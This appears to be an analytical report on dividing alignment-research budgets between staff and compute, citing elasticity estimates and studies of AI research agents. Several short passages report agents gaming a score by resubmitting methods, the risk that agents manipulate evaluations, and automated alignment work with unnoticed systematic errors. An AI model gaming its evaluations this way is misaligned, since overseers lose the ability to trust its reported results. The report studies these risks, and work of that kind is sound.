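A theory group that has divided its money well between researchers and compute gets the same benefit from an extra dollar spent on either, however large its payroll. If it has divided the money badly, the size of the payroll alone doesn't show which one it needs more of.

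Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use the same shortcut for a frontier AI company. They guess that compute takes 59 to 75 percent of its research budget and conclude that 1 percent more compute would raise research output by about two thirds of a percent. The accuracy of the shortcut depends on how well the company judges where its money is most useful.

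For larger changes, the result also depends on σ. The next table shows the effect of doubling a group's compute with its staff fixed, and of instead spending the same money on hiring or splitting it between staff and compute in the old proportions. The 5 percent column could describe a theory or governance group.

| Use of the extra money | θ = 5%, σ = 1 | θ = 5%, σ = 0.5 | θ = 47%, σ = 1 | θ = 47%, σ = 0.5 |
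|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double compute | +3.5% | +2.6% | +39% | +31% |
| Hire more researchers | +5.0% | +5.0% | +40% | +33% |
| Keep the old proportions | +5.0% | +5.0% | +47% | +47% |

For σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. Doubling compute then gives 1/(0.95 + 0.05/2) = 1.026 at a 5 percent compute share and 1/(0.53 + 0.47/2) = 1.31 at a 47 percent share.

Doubling compute gives the worst result in every column, although the first extra dollar was worth the same everywhere. For the group with a 5 percent compute share, the money that doubles its compute would buy only about 5 percent more researcher time, so diminishing returns set in much sooner for compute.

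These figures assume constant returns (doubling both inputs doubles output) and a budget already split well between the two. The invented group from the first section, with its sixty-day queue for the GPUs, doesn't meet the second assumption. Compute was 20 percent of its budget, and a second set of GPUs would have raised its compute spending by 58 percent. The formula predicts a gain of 8 to 10 percent, but the group would have gone from finishing three experiments a month to at least five, a gain of two thirds or more. Compute's share of the budget was far below its elasticity, so 20 percent was the wrong value for θ.

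### An estimate from computer vision

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated these elasticities from research results instead of budgets. They collected 151 computer vision models, published between 2012 and 2021, that either classified images or located objects within them. Both tasks have standard tests. For each model, they recorded how much compute it took and how far it improved on the baseline models researchers used at the time.

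To measure the team as well, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning publications. The network combined the available data about a paper's authors into the one score that best predicted the paper's citations and its journal's rank. They then estimated how much progress rose with compute and with this score, which they call human capital.

In image classification, 1 percent more compute was associated with 0.11 to 0.14 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more human capital with 0.25 to 0.35 percent. In object detection, the figures were about 0.25 percent for compute and 0.32 to 0.35 percent for human capital. Dividing compute's figure (its elasticity) by the sum of the two gives the share of its budget that a well-run group would spend on compute, which is between 29 and 44 percent, depending on the task and the version of the model.

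Researchers in other fields spend far less on equipment. Besiroglu and colleagues put capital's share at 3 to 20 percent across American science and engineering fields, with chemistry at 14 percent and physics at 15. Empirical alignment groups look more like the vision researchers. Redwood's compute share in 2024 was about 43 percent, and the compute share for a fellow was about 33 percent with benefits, workspace and mentoring included. If experiments on language models resemble this vision research, those groups aren't obviously spending too little or too much on compute.

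The range is less certain than it looks because human capital has no natural unit. If a team that scores twice as high is worth four times as much, the elasticity of human capital falls by half, and compute's share rises from 34 to 51 percent in one of the estimates that combine both tasks. The data may also omit failed and preliminary runs, which matter a great deal to a research budget.

The estimates also cast doubt on constant returns. In the combined estimates, the two elasticities add up to between 0.42 and 0.47, so doubling both the team's human capital and its compute would speed up progress by 34 to 39 percent, compared with 100 percent under constant returns. With returns that low, the 39 percent gain in the table shrinks to about 15 percent, and the 3.5 percent gain to 1.5 percent. The gains from hiring shrink in the same way, so lower returns affect how much extra money achieves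 more than how it should be split between hiring and compute.

Besiroglu and colleagues found values of σ tightly clustered around 1, and slightly above 1 where they had the most data. But they used an approximation built around σ = 1, which would be less reliable if the true value were far from 1.

### Four companies and two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how AI companies reacted to prices. The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. The paper reports 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but the years it lists add up to 25.

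Their method starts from the condition that the last dollar does equally well in both inputs. Solving it for the ratio of compute to labor and taking logarithms gives

ln(C/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

σ is the slope on a graph of the logarithm of the compute-to-labor ratio against the logarithm of the relative price of labor. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu gave each company its own constant so that a company that always used more compute than the others would not distort the slope.

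In this first version, σ came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments near the size of a company's largest models, on the assumption that useful experiments must grow as those models do. To do this, it adds the company's training compute to the equation as a control. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

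| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

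*Standard errors in parentheses.*

Noise doesn't explain the gap between the columns. Whitfill and Wu also calculated larger standard errors for the main estimates, 0.66 and 0.42, and the 95 percent ranges still don't overlap (roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7).

The two versions use different prices for compute. One uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell steeply while wages did not. Companies came to spend a larger share on compute. As in the example of the half-price GPUs, that points to a σ above 1. The other version uses the price of a full-size experiment, which rose because the largest models grew faster than computation got cheaper. If computation costs a tenth as much and a full-size experiment needs a thousand times more of it, the experiment costs a hundred times as much as before. Companies that keep buying something whose price has risen that much presumably can't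 do without it, which points to a σ below 1.

Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt each version. If the first were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The second depends on weaker data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they divided estimates of each company's training compute by three, based on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024.

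If the true fraction never changed, being wrong about its value would do no harm, because the constant would absorb the error. But assuming a fixed fraction also means assuming that every company can run the same number of frontier experiments every year. Training compute then appears on both sides of the second equation, and the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong." The equation explains 98 percent of the variation in the data, but that is little reassurance, because an equation with the same variable on both sides will always fit well.

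The estimate in the first column also depends on how compute is calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but one alternative calculation lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, about one standard error below 1. On that estimate, compute and researchers would be mild complements, or neither complements nor substitutes.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises as training runs grow, the question that separates the two columns.

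### Borrowing σ from factories

Before these estimates existed, people arguing about AI research used values of σ from manufacturing. Epoch AI cited a study by Oberfield and Raval that put the elasticity between labor and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of AI and jobs in developing countries, cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from later work by the same economists, and cautions that this range is for traditional capital rather than AI.

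The argument was about whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress enormously without more chips. If σ is below 1, they couldn't, because however much labor a company added, its output would never pass θ^(1/ρ) times today's level. That limit is about five times today's level if θ is one half and σ is 0.7. A similar limit applies to adding compute without people. With σ = 0.5, unlimited compute would raise the output of the 5 percent group by 5 percent and that of the 47 percent group by 89 percent.

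Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), objects to applying the estimate from manufacturing studies to AI research, partly because those studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, while the debate concerns increases in labor of many orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection to a forecast about millions of AI researchers, but a weaker one for a group deciding whether to double its GPUs, because doubling stays within the range the studies cover.

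Most studies measure what happens within a year or so, but longer-run studies find values closer to 1. The economist Chad Jones suggests that people need time to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs. That seems plausible for a research group, which might spend its first six months with a large new cluster running its old experiments faster before designing any that needed the cluster.

Davidson also points out that factory studies count workers but don't measure their skill. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. A manager may therefore gain far more from replacing an average researcher with an excellent one than from the same percentage increase in headcount, and σ doesn't describe that choice.

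Davidson also thinks we should count experiments rather than compute, because better algorithms let researchers run more experiments with the same compute. A skeptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, which is the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's second column. Davidson answers that researchers can learn from small experiments, and that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing progress. But companies hired many more researchers over the same period, and they may have made up for some of the missing experiments. His evidence is therefore strong against a σ of zero, where extra researchers couldn't have helped, but much weaker against a σ of 0.5.

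Davidson puts the most weight on two other arguments. First, AI research has several routes to progress, and a company short of chips can take the one that needs the fewest. Second, unlimited talented labor could do so much to choose, shrink and cut short experiments that he finds a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible. He settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, or a σ between about 0.83 and 1, based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. He grants that a skeptic could accept the low ceiling.

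Even a σ from AI research may describe substitution between things other than researchers and compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61 for how well progress on one research task makes up for a lack of progress on another. In that model, compute means the inference compute that runs AI researchers, which the next section covers, and shortages of compute for experiments are left out. Using 0.61 in the formula above would therefore be a mistake.

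### What carries over to alignment

The uncertainty about σ matters less for a group's ordinary decisions than the dispute suggests. The next table applies the formula with three values of σ, including Whitfill and Wu's first estimate.

| σ | Double compute, θ = 5% | Double compute, θ = 47% | Ten times the compute, θ = 5% | Ten times the compute, θ = 47% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.6% | +31% | +4.7% | +73% |
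| 1 | +3.5% | +39% | +12% | +195% |
| 2.58 | +4.4% | +44% | +27% | +334% |

When a group doubles its compute, the gain depends far more on whether compute's share is 5 or 47 percent than on whether σ is 0.5 or 2.58. The exception is a σ close to zero, where compute alone would add almost nothing at either share. For a tenfold increase, like the one OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted, σ matters a great deal. A team with a 47 percent share would get less than twice its current output if σ is 0.5, and more than four times if σ is 2.58.

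These estimates of σ all come from AI capability research or from factories. Whether they apply to an alignment agenda depends partly on whether its experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu's second version includes a factor for how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Capability researchers can learn from small experiments because accuracy tends to improve smoothly and predictably with scale. But an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a model would deceive its overseers may learn little from a model too weak to try.

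For such agendas, σ seems more likely to be low. It is probably higher for a study that works just as well on a small open model, because a researcher can redesign the experiment to fit the GPUs she has. Most current work may be of this kind, since little of the safety research sampled in 2025 depended on frontier models, although researchers also choose questions they can afford to study.

Substitution is also easier for the field than for a single project. A project to find every feature of a large model may have no use for more people without more GPUs, but if GPUs are expensive, a funder can support work on probes and theory instead. The field then substitutes labor for compute, even if no individual group does.

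Measuring σ for alignment research would be difficult. Besiroglu and colleagues could judge a vision model by its accuracy on a shared test. An unlearning study could similarly count how often attacks recover the dangerous knowledge, but a safety case or a new definition of honesty has no such score. Counting papers would overstate the output of agendas that produce short ones.

Whitfill and Wu's method avoids this problem, since it needs only inputs and prices. But the tax returns of alignment nonprofits have no line for compute, and many groups can't respond freely to prices. A group whose grant covers only salaries will keep the same ratio of compute to labor however cheap GPUs become. Its estimated σ would be zero, even if its researchers could easily have used compute in place of an assistant. A group that gets its compute through free credits has no price to respond to.

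Experiments would give better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. Cunningham and colleagues would vary labor as well, which they admit is expensive, so they also suggest a cheaper substitute, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. For a group with a 47 percent compute share and constant returns, doubling researchers would add 44 percent and doubling compute 39 percent if σ were 1, compared with 36 and 31 percent if σ were 0.5. Doubling both would add 100 percent in either case. Few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish these two values of σ.

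A fellowship could test this in alignment research by doubling the compute of randomly chosen fellows and having judges score every project without knowing who got more. Research projects vary widely in quality, so the test would need many fellows. If the standard deviation of the scores were as large as their average, detecting a 35 percent gain would take about 130 fellows with extra compute and 130 without. Distinguishing an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 from one of 0.5 would mean telling a 39 percent gain from a 31 percent gain, which would take about 2,500 fellows in each group. The Anthropic program has had a little over 200 fellows since it began.

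## How do AI research agents change the split?

AI research agents shift some of a group's spending from labor to compute. The tokens they use count as compute even when they do a research assistant's work, so compute's share of spending can rise substantially without the group running more experiments.

### Compute that does the work of people

Suppose a group spends *E* on compute for experiments, *A* on compute for agents and *W* on people. Its compute share is

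(E + A) / (E + A + W)

The hypothetical group from the first section spends $1.5 million a year, including $20,000 on agent tokens. One of its five researchers leaves, and instead of replacing her, the group spends the $240,000 it had spent on her each year on agents. A year later, running agents costs a tenth as much, and the group's usage stays the same.

| | Five researchers | Four researchers and more agents | Agents ten times cheaper |
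|---|---|---|---|
| People (W) | $1,200,000 | $960,000 | $960,000 |
| Experiments (E) | $280,000 | $280,000 | $280,000 |
| Agents (A) | $20,000 | $260,000 | $26,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,500,000** | **$1,500,000** | **$1,266,000** |
| **Compute share** | **20 percent** | **36 percent** | **24 percent** |

The group runs the same experiments throughout, but someone who saw only the compute share might think it had bought a cluster in the first year and gone back to hiring people in the second. Combining compute for agents with compute for experiments would also distort an estimate of σ, because agents replace researchers far more easily than GPU time for experiments does.

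Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a close relative of the compute share as one of 14 ways to track how far AI companies have automated their research. They call it the capital share:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

As AI systems take over work from people, this number should rise. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it could also rise because a company trained larger models, paid more for chips or wasted compute. They suggest reading it alongside a second metric, which breaks compute down by use, such as training, experiments, internal agents and serving customers. In the example above, the second metric would show that only *A* had changed.

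The capital share is probably straightforward to calculate for a company with a finance department. It is harder for alignment nonprofits, whose tax returns have no line for compute. A small group could do most of the accounting by giving its agents their own API key, so that their tokens appear on a separate bill.

### Agents on problems with a score

Whether agents can do researchers' work depends heavily on the task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to fix ten known problems in small open models. The problems included deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy, which here meant giving up a correct answer to agree with the user.

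A team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic or in its fellows program. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and posted the result where the other four could read it.

The score came from three to five benchmarks per problem. For each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

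(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. This made it harder for an agent to get a high score by doing well on a single benchmark.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

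Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and spent up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues make clear that the comparison gave the agents an advantage. The human researchers submitted a plan and never saw how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. On three of the seven problems, every human idea either damaged the model's general abilities too much or scored zero. A second attempt might have fixed these failures.

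The check on general abilities was also fairly loose, since it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. All ten methods the agents reported made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. But the agents worked for much longer, so the total costs were closer. Five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, while one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200. The agents also needed GPUs, whose cost the paper doesn't report. If training and scoring a method took an hour on a GPU that rents for $4, 150 methods would add $600, bringing a full run to $1,560, somewhat more than the cost of one human idea.

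The agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours, much less than a full run. By then, five agents would have spent about $130 on tokens, while the four or so human ideas for each problem cost up to $5,000.

People also had to prepare the tests. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 of the model's answers by hand. The ten problems used roughly 40 to 60 safety benchmarks, which makes 2,000 to 3,000 items to inspect. At two minutes per item and $150 an hour, the inspection would cost $10,000 to $15,000, more than the $9,600 that all ten teams of agents could have spent on tokens.

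### Agents on open questions

The same model did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a research question from each of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors review the results.

One question, from a team that included AISI researchers, was whether a language model's persona can be broken into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed. For each question, the agents had six days and $3,000 of API credits, plus GPU credits.

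The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

Most of the trouble came from poor judgment. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap." AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that their drafts fell short. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never started over.

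More money would probably not have helped, because both agents used less than half of their API credits. Kirgis and colleagues then gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them already doubted that AI would soon start improving itself at a runaway pace. But their findings also contradicted a common expectation. Before the experiment, nearly all the collaborators they surveyed thought the agents would get stuck on errors, and the agents got past almost all of them.

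The two studies also show how much the price of an agent can vary. In the next table, the first figure comes from Chen and colleagues, and the second and third are estimates made by dividing API spending by running time.

| | API cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One Opus 4.8 agent fixing a known problem | $4 | $35,000 |
| Opus 4.8 on an open question | about $8 | about $70,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on an open question | about $60 | about $530,000 |
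| A researcher who costs $300,000 | $150 | $300,000 |

*Agents run all year without stopping. The researcher works 2,000 hours.*

The cheapest agents spent much of their time waiting for a model to train, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran several agents at once. If a group replaced an assistant with agents, compute's share of its spending could therefore rise slightly, or tokens could become its largest expense.

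These prices don't include the cost of reading what the agents write. Kirgis and colleagues report that an expert needs days to do a careful review. At $300,000 a year, two days of a researcher's time cost $2,400, about twice the cost of the tokens Opus 4.8 used to produce either paper.

### Which agendas agents reach first

Both main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of model can't explain the difference in results. The most likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues' agents could find out within about an hour whether an idea had worked, while it took an expert to see what was wrong with the papers.

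The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in an essay on automating alignment research. He calls much of the field empirical alignment research and thinks it resembles normal science, in which people test claims with experiments and have a good record of judging the work. Conceptual alignment research depends more on people thinking about whether an argument is right, which he considers a weaker check. Researchers still disagree about which existing alignment work is good.

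Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can check through experiments or formal proofs. He expects agents that do empirical research to help automate the rest, for example by testing ways to supervise AI systems or catch them scheming.

He also points out that people judge research partly by who produced it. A manager usually has good reason to think a colleague is trying to get the right answer and not just to please her. She has less reason to assume this about an AI system, so she has to check its work more closely, even when it looks as good as a colleague's.

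*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, explains how automating alignment research could go wrong. The research includes many vaguely defined tasks, some of them hard to supervise. On those tasks, agents will make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The research will then look convincing, and a company may be confident that its next model is safe when it isn't. That is worse than finding no solution, because a company that knows it has failed can stop.

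If this is right, agents will make human judgment scarcer relative to everything else. Suppose a project takes *a* hours of work that agents could do and *b* hours of judgment that only a person can supply, and that checking the agents takes her another *c* hours. Agents then multiply the number of projects she can finish by

(a + b) / (b + c)

If agents can do 80 hours of a 100-hour project and the other 20 hours require the researcher's judgment, she can finish five times as many projects when the agents' work needs no checking. If checking takes her 30 hours per project, she can finish twice as many. If it takes 80 hours, she can finish no more than she could without agents.

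In the first two cases, an hour of her judgment is worth more than it was before. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that people at AI companies could become more valuable, and headcount could even grow, until AI systems can do the last tasks that require people. A group's compute share could rise at the same time, so a rising share doesn't show that the group needs fewer people.

Where a score replaces most of the checking, the next shortage is likely to be GPUs, so cheap agents could turn an empirical agenda from labor-bound to compute-bound. Testing 150 methods on small models costs perhaps $600. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens costs about $730 per run at the prices used earlier, so 150 such tests would cost about $110,000, while the agents would still cost less than $1,000. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only after a model has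 worked on a task for days, which would make each test even slower and more expensive.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the best counterexample to the idea that agents will reach abstract work last. A proof assistant checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the author. In late 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote the proof in Lean, a formal language. Aristotle reportedly took about six hours, and Lean checked the proof in about a minute.

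If agents could do this for theorems about AI systems, the split might change most for theory groups, because they now spend almost nothing on compute. Forethought puts the cost of one staff member at $317,000 a year. If a theorist cost that much, an agent working for her around the clock all year at $8 an hour would bring compute to 18 percent of their combined cost. At $60 an hour, compute would be 62 percent, even if she ran no experiments on AI models.

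Lean can't check how much a proof settles. The Erdős proof was correct, but mathematicians soon pointed out that Aristotle had proved an easier version of the question and left the harder one open. Seeing this took knowledge of the problem's history. In alignment theory too, agents may take over much of the proving and leave theorists with more statements to judge.

Using many agents may also help less than expected in the search for new concepts, because copies of one model, like theorists with the same training, may all overlook the same idea. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. When five agents working on another problem each started from a different human idea, after about 20 attempts their methods were no more varied than those of other teams. The lack of variety did not visibly lower their scores, but the published literature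 already contained good methods for these problems.

In governance-adjacent work, agents could probably help soonest with measurement, because an analyst can check an agent's entry for a data center against a permit or a satellite image in a few minutes. Deciding whether a verification scheme would satisfy two rival governments is much closer to what Carlsmith calls conceptual research.

### Buying AI labor by the million

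If agents can do useful safety research, donors can pay for more of it without waiting for groups to hire. The case for doing so is largely about speed. Carlsmith worries about a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI capabilities while safety still depends on a few slow and expensive people.

Donors may also have more money than existing groups can use. Rough estimates of the money available for AI safety philanthropy range from $40 billion to almost $100 billion, most of it in Anthropic shares that their owners can't yet freely sell. Nonprofits in the field spend about $1 billion a year. Inference compute is one of the few things donors could buy much more of.

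Supporters of large automation grants suggest paying them out in stages. The following amounts are an illustration of how such a grant might grow.

| Stage | People and overhead | Compute | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $2 million | $3 million | 60 percent |
| Second grant | $4 million | $10 million | 71 percent |
| Third grant | $8 million | $100 million | 93 percent |

Before the first grant, the funder and the group agree on a measure of safety, such as the number of serious, distinct faults a system finds in AI models. The group gets the next grant only if the measure keeps improving as spending rises. Supporters see monitoring and automated testing as good places to start. They are much less sure about conceptual research, where they find current models' ideas surprisingly weak.

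One objection is that too few people could direct and check so much work. If all $100 million went to agents that wrote papers for $1,100 of tokens each, roughly what Opus 4.8 used per paper, they would write about 90,000 papers. Even at one day per review, checking them all would take 360 person-years and cost about $109 million, but the third grant has only $8 million for people.

A group could avoid most of that reading if it had a score that identified the best few results. But then the whole grant would depend on the score, and agents do try to cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better result by luck. None of those became a reported method, but they warn that an agent more intent on a high score might manipulate the evaluation itself.

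Supporters of the grants accept that agents may learn to raise the measure without making anything safer, and think that would be a good reason to end the grant. This works if someone notices the problem, but Bowkis and colleagues are worried about errors that nobody notices. A funder could reduce the risk by paying a separate group to check the results with tests the agents never saw, which would again require skilled people.

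Another objection is that hardly anyone has proposed a good way to spend this much. Supporters reply that researchers don't ask for $100 million because funders have never seemed likely to give it, and that an open offer would bring in proposals. That is plausible, and a few first-year grants of $5 million would test it fairly cheaply. However, the people best able to design such projects are probably the senior researchers safety groups already struggle to hire.

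Each of the ten problems in Chen and colleagues' study cost at most about $1,600 in tokens and GPU time, on the estimates above. At that price, a $100 million grant would pay for work on more than 60,000 good problems, each with its own carefully checked benchmarks, and nobody has a list anywhere near that long. If the agents tested their methods on a 70-billion-parameter model instead, the same money would cover about 900 problems. That number is more believable, but less than 1 percent of the grant would then go to AI labor and the rest to experiments.

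## When should money go to hiring, and when to compute?

New money should go to hiring or compute, whichever would produce more progress for the same sum. A research lead or funder can estimate this by looking for signs of a shortage, asking managers what more people or more compute would achieve, and adjusting their answers so that both options cost the same.

### Signs of each shortage

| Sign | Likely shortage | What else could explain it |
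|---|---|---|
| Jobs wait days for GPUs | Compute | Slow code, or someone holding machines she isn't using |
| Researchers use a smaller model, repeat runs less often or cap an agent's tokens | Compute | The larger experiment wouldn't change the conclusion |
| Credits or reserved GPUs sit idle | Labor | The credits are for the wrong provider |
| Nobody has analyzed finished runs | Labor | The runs weren't worth doing |

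A month of usage logs is usually enough to check for queues and idle machines. Experiments that researchers scaled down for lack of compute are harder to spot, because the logs don't include the larger runs they never started. The lead has to ask each researcher what she would have done with ten times the compute.

The choice between hiring and compute can greatly affect research. Standard evaluations limit how much compute an AI agent may use on a task, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising those limits changes how hard a task agents can solve and how fast frontier models appear to improve. A team that set a low limit to save money may be underestimating the models it tests. In interpretability, *NNsight and NDIF*, which presents shared tools for experimenting on the internals of open models, describes a growing gap between the most capable models and the ones researchers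 study in detail.

Some groups show signs of needing both more staff and more compute. If jobs wait every afternoon while the same GPUs sit idle all weekend, the group should try a better schedule before it spends money on either.

### Three questions for managers

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with:

1. twice the researchers and the same compute
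2. twice the compute and the same researchers
3. twice as much of both

Questions meant to reveal how well compute and labor substitute for each other in AI research can also help a group of five plan its budget. The group has too few projects for the randomized experiments described earlier, but it can rent extra GPUs for a month and count how many more experiments it finishes. A similar trial with a new colleague is much harder to arrange.

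The questions need to specify a time period and define progress, for example as the number of results in the next year that could change a decision. People tend to name the shortage they run into, so the lead should ask several of them separately, including people who wait for GPUs and people who supervise new staff.

The third answer is a check on the other two. Suppose doubling the researchers would add 50 percent and doubling the compute would add 10 percent. If the gains compound, doubling both should add 65 percent, since 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65. A much higher answer suggests that extra people need extra compute to be useful, and that the group should spend on both. If the answer is much lower, something else is probably limiting the work, such as a lack of good ideas, and more money may not help much however the group spends it.

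### The same $300,000 for three groups

The answers aren't comparable yet, because doubling a group's staff can cost a hundred times as much as doubling its compute. If doubling an input would raise progress by a fraction *g*, then raising spending on it from *B* to *B* + *m* raises progress by

(1 + m/B)^(log₂(1 + g)) − 1

When *m* equals *B*, this gives back *g*. The formula assumes that every further doubling helps by the same percentage.

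The next table applies it to three invented groups. Each group has five researchers, and each researcher costs $300,000 a year, so a $300,000 donation would pay for either a sixth researcher for a year or more compute.

| | Theorists | Evaluation team using APIs | Interpretability team on large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor now | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Compute now | $15,000 | $150,000 | $700,000 |
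| Twice the researchers | +60% | +50% | +15% |
| Twice the compute | +1% | +5% | +60% |
| Twice both | +62% | +60% | +100% |
| **$300,000 on a researcher** | **+13%** | **+11%** | **+4%** |
| **$300,000 on compute** | **+4%** | **+8%** | **+27%** |

The theorists should spend a little of the money on compute first and the rest on hiring a colleague. Spending another $15,000 on compute would double what they have and add 1 percent to their progress, while $15,000 of researcher time would add only 0.7 percent.

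Even the 4 percent in the theorists' column probably overstates the benefit of compute. Spending the whole $300,000 on compute would give them 21 times as much as they have now, and since the first doubling would help them so little, the fourth may not help at all. If their manager had answered 3 percent instead of 1, the formula would have rated compute about equal to hiring, so it isn't reliable when an input starts out this small. It is better to ask the theorists directly what they would do with $300,000 of compute.

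A good use for compute could reverse the decision to hire. The group might have a prediction that is ready to test on real networks, or a long list of formal statements for AI agents to try to prove. The case for hiring also depends on having work that several people can share. If most of the work has to happen in sequence, doubling the group from five theorists to ten might increase its output by only 5 percent. A sixth theorist would then add about 1 percent, and the donor should probably fund another group instead.

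For the evaluation team, hiring is a slightly better use of the money. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on shared tests, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, $300,000 would buy 163,000 runs. Reading each one for two minutes would take 2.7 years of full-time work. The team could read a sample or have a model do the reading, but someone would still have to check the model's judgments.

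If the manager had estimated that doubling compute would add 10 percent instead of 5, the result would reverse, with API access raising progress by 16 percent and hiring by 11. Few managers can tell 5 percent from 10, so the team should treat the two options as tied and look at the signs again. If it has been capping its agents' tokens, compute is the better choice.

The team may also be able to make its current budget go further. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a test in which the cost of the same tasks varied 33-fold depending on the agent's setup, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. If the team found a setup that worked equally well at a third of the cost, its $150,000 would go as far as $450,000 does now, the same result the donor's whole gift would achieve.

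The interpretability team should spend the gift on compute. It now rents 32 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, and the gift would pay for almost 14 more. Its manager expects doubling both inputs to increase output by 100 percent, more than the 84 percent obtained by compounding, so the team would eventually need more people to use more GPUs. Accounting for this with the CES formula from the section on substitution changes neither result by more than two percentage points.

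Hiring an engineer could help this team more than renting more GPUs. In one test that recorded the internal activity of a 30-billion-parameter model, *vLLM-Lens* was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, a popular interpretability tool. If work like this takes up half of the team's GPU time and an engineer makes it eight times faster, the team will get 1.8 times as much out of its existing GPUs. By the same formula, its progress would rise by 48 percent, compared with 27 percent from renting more GPUs.

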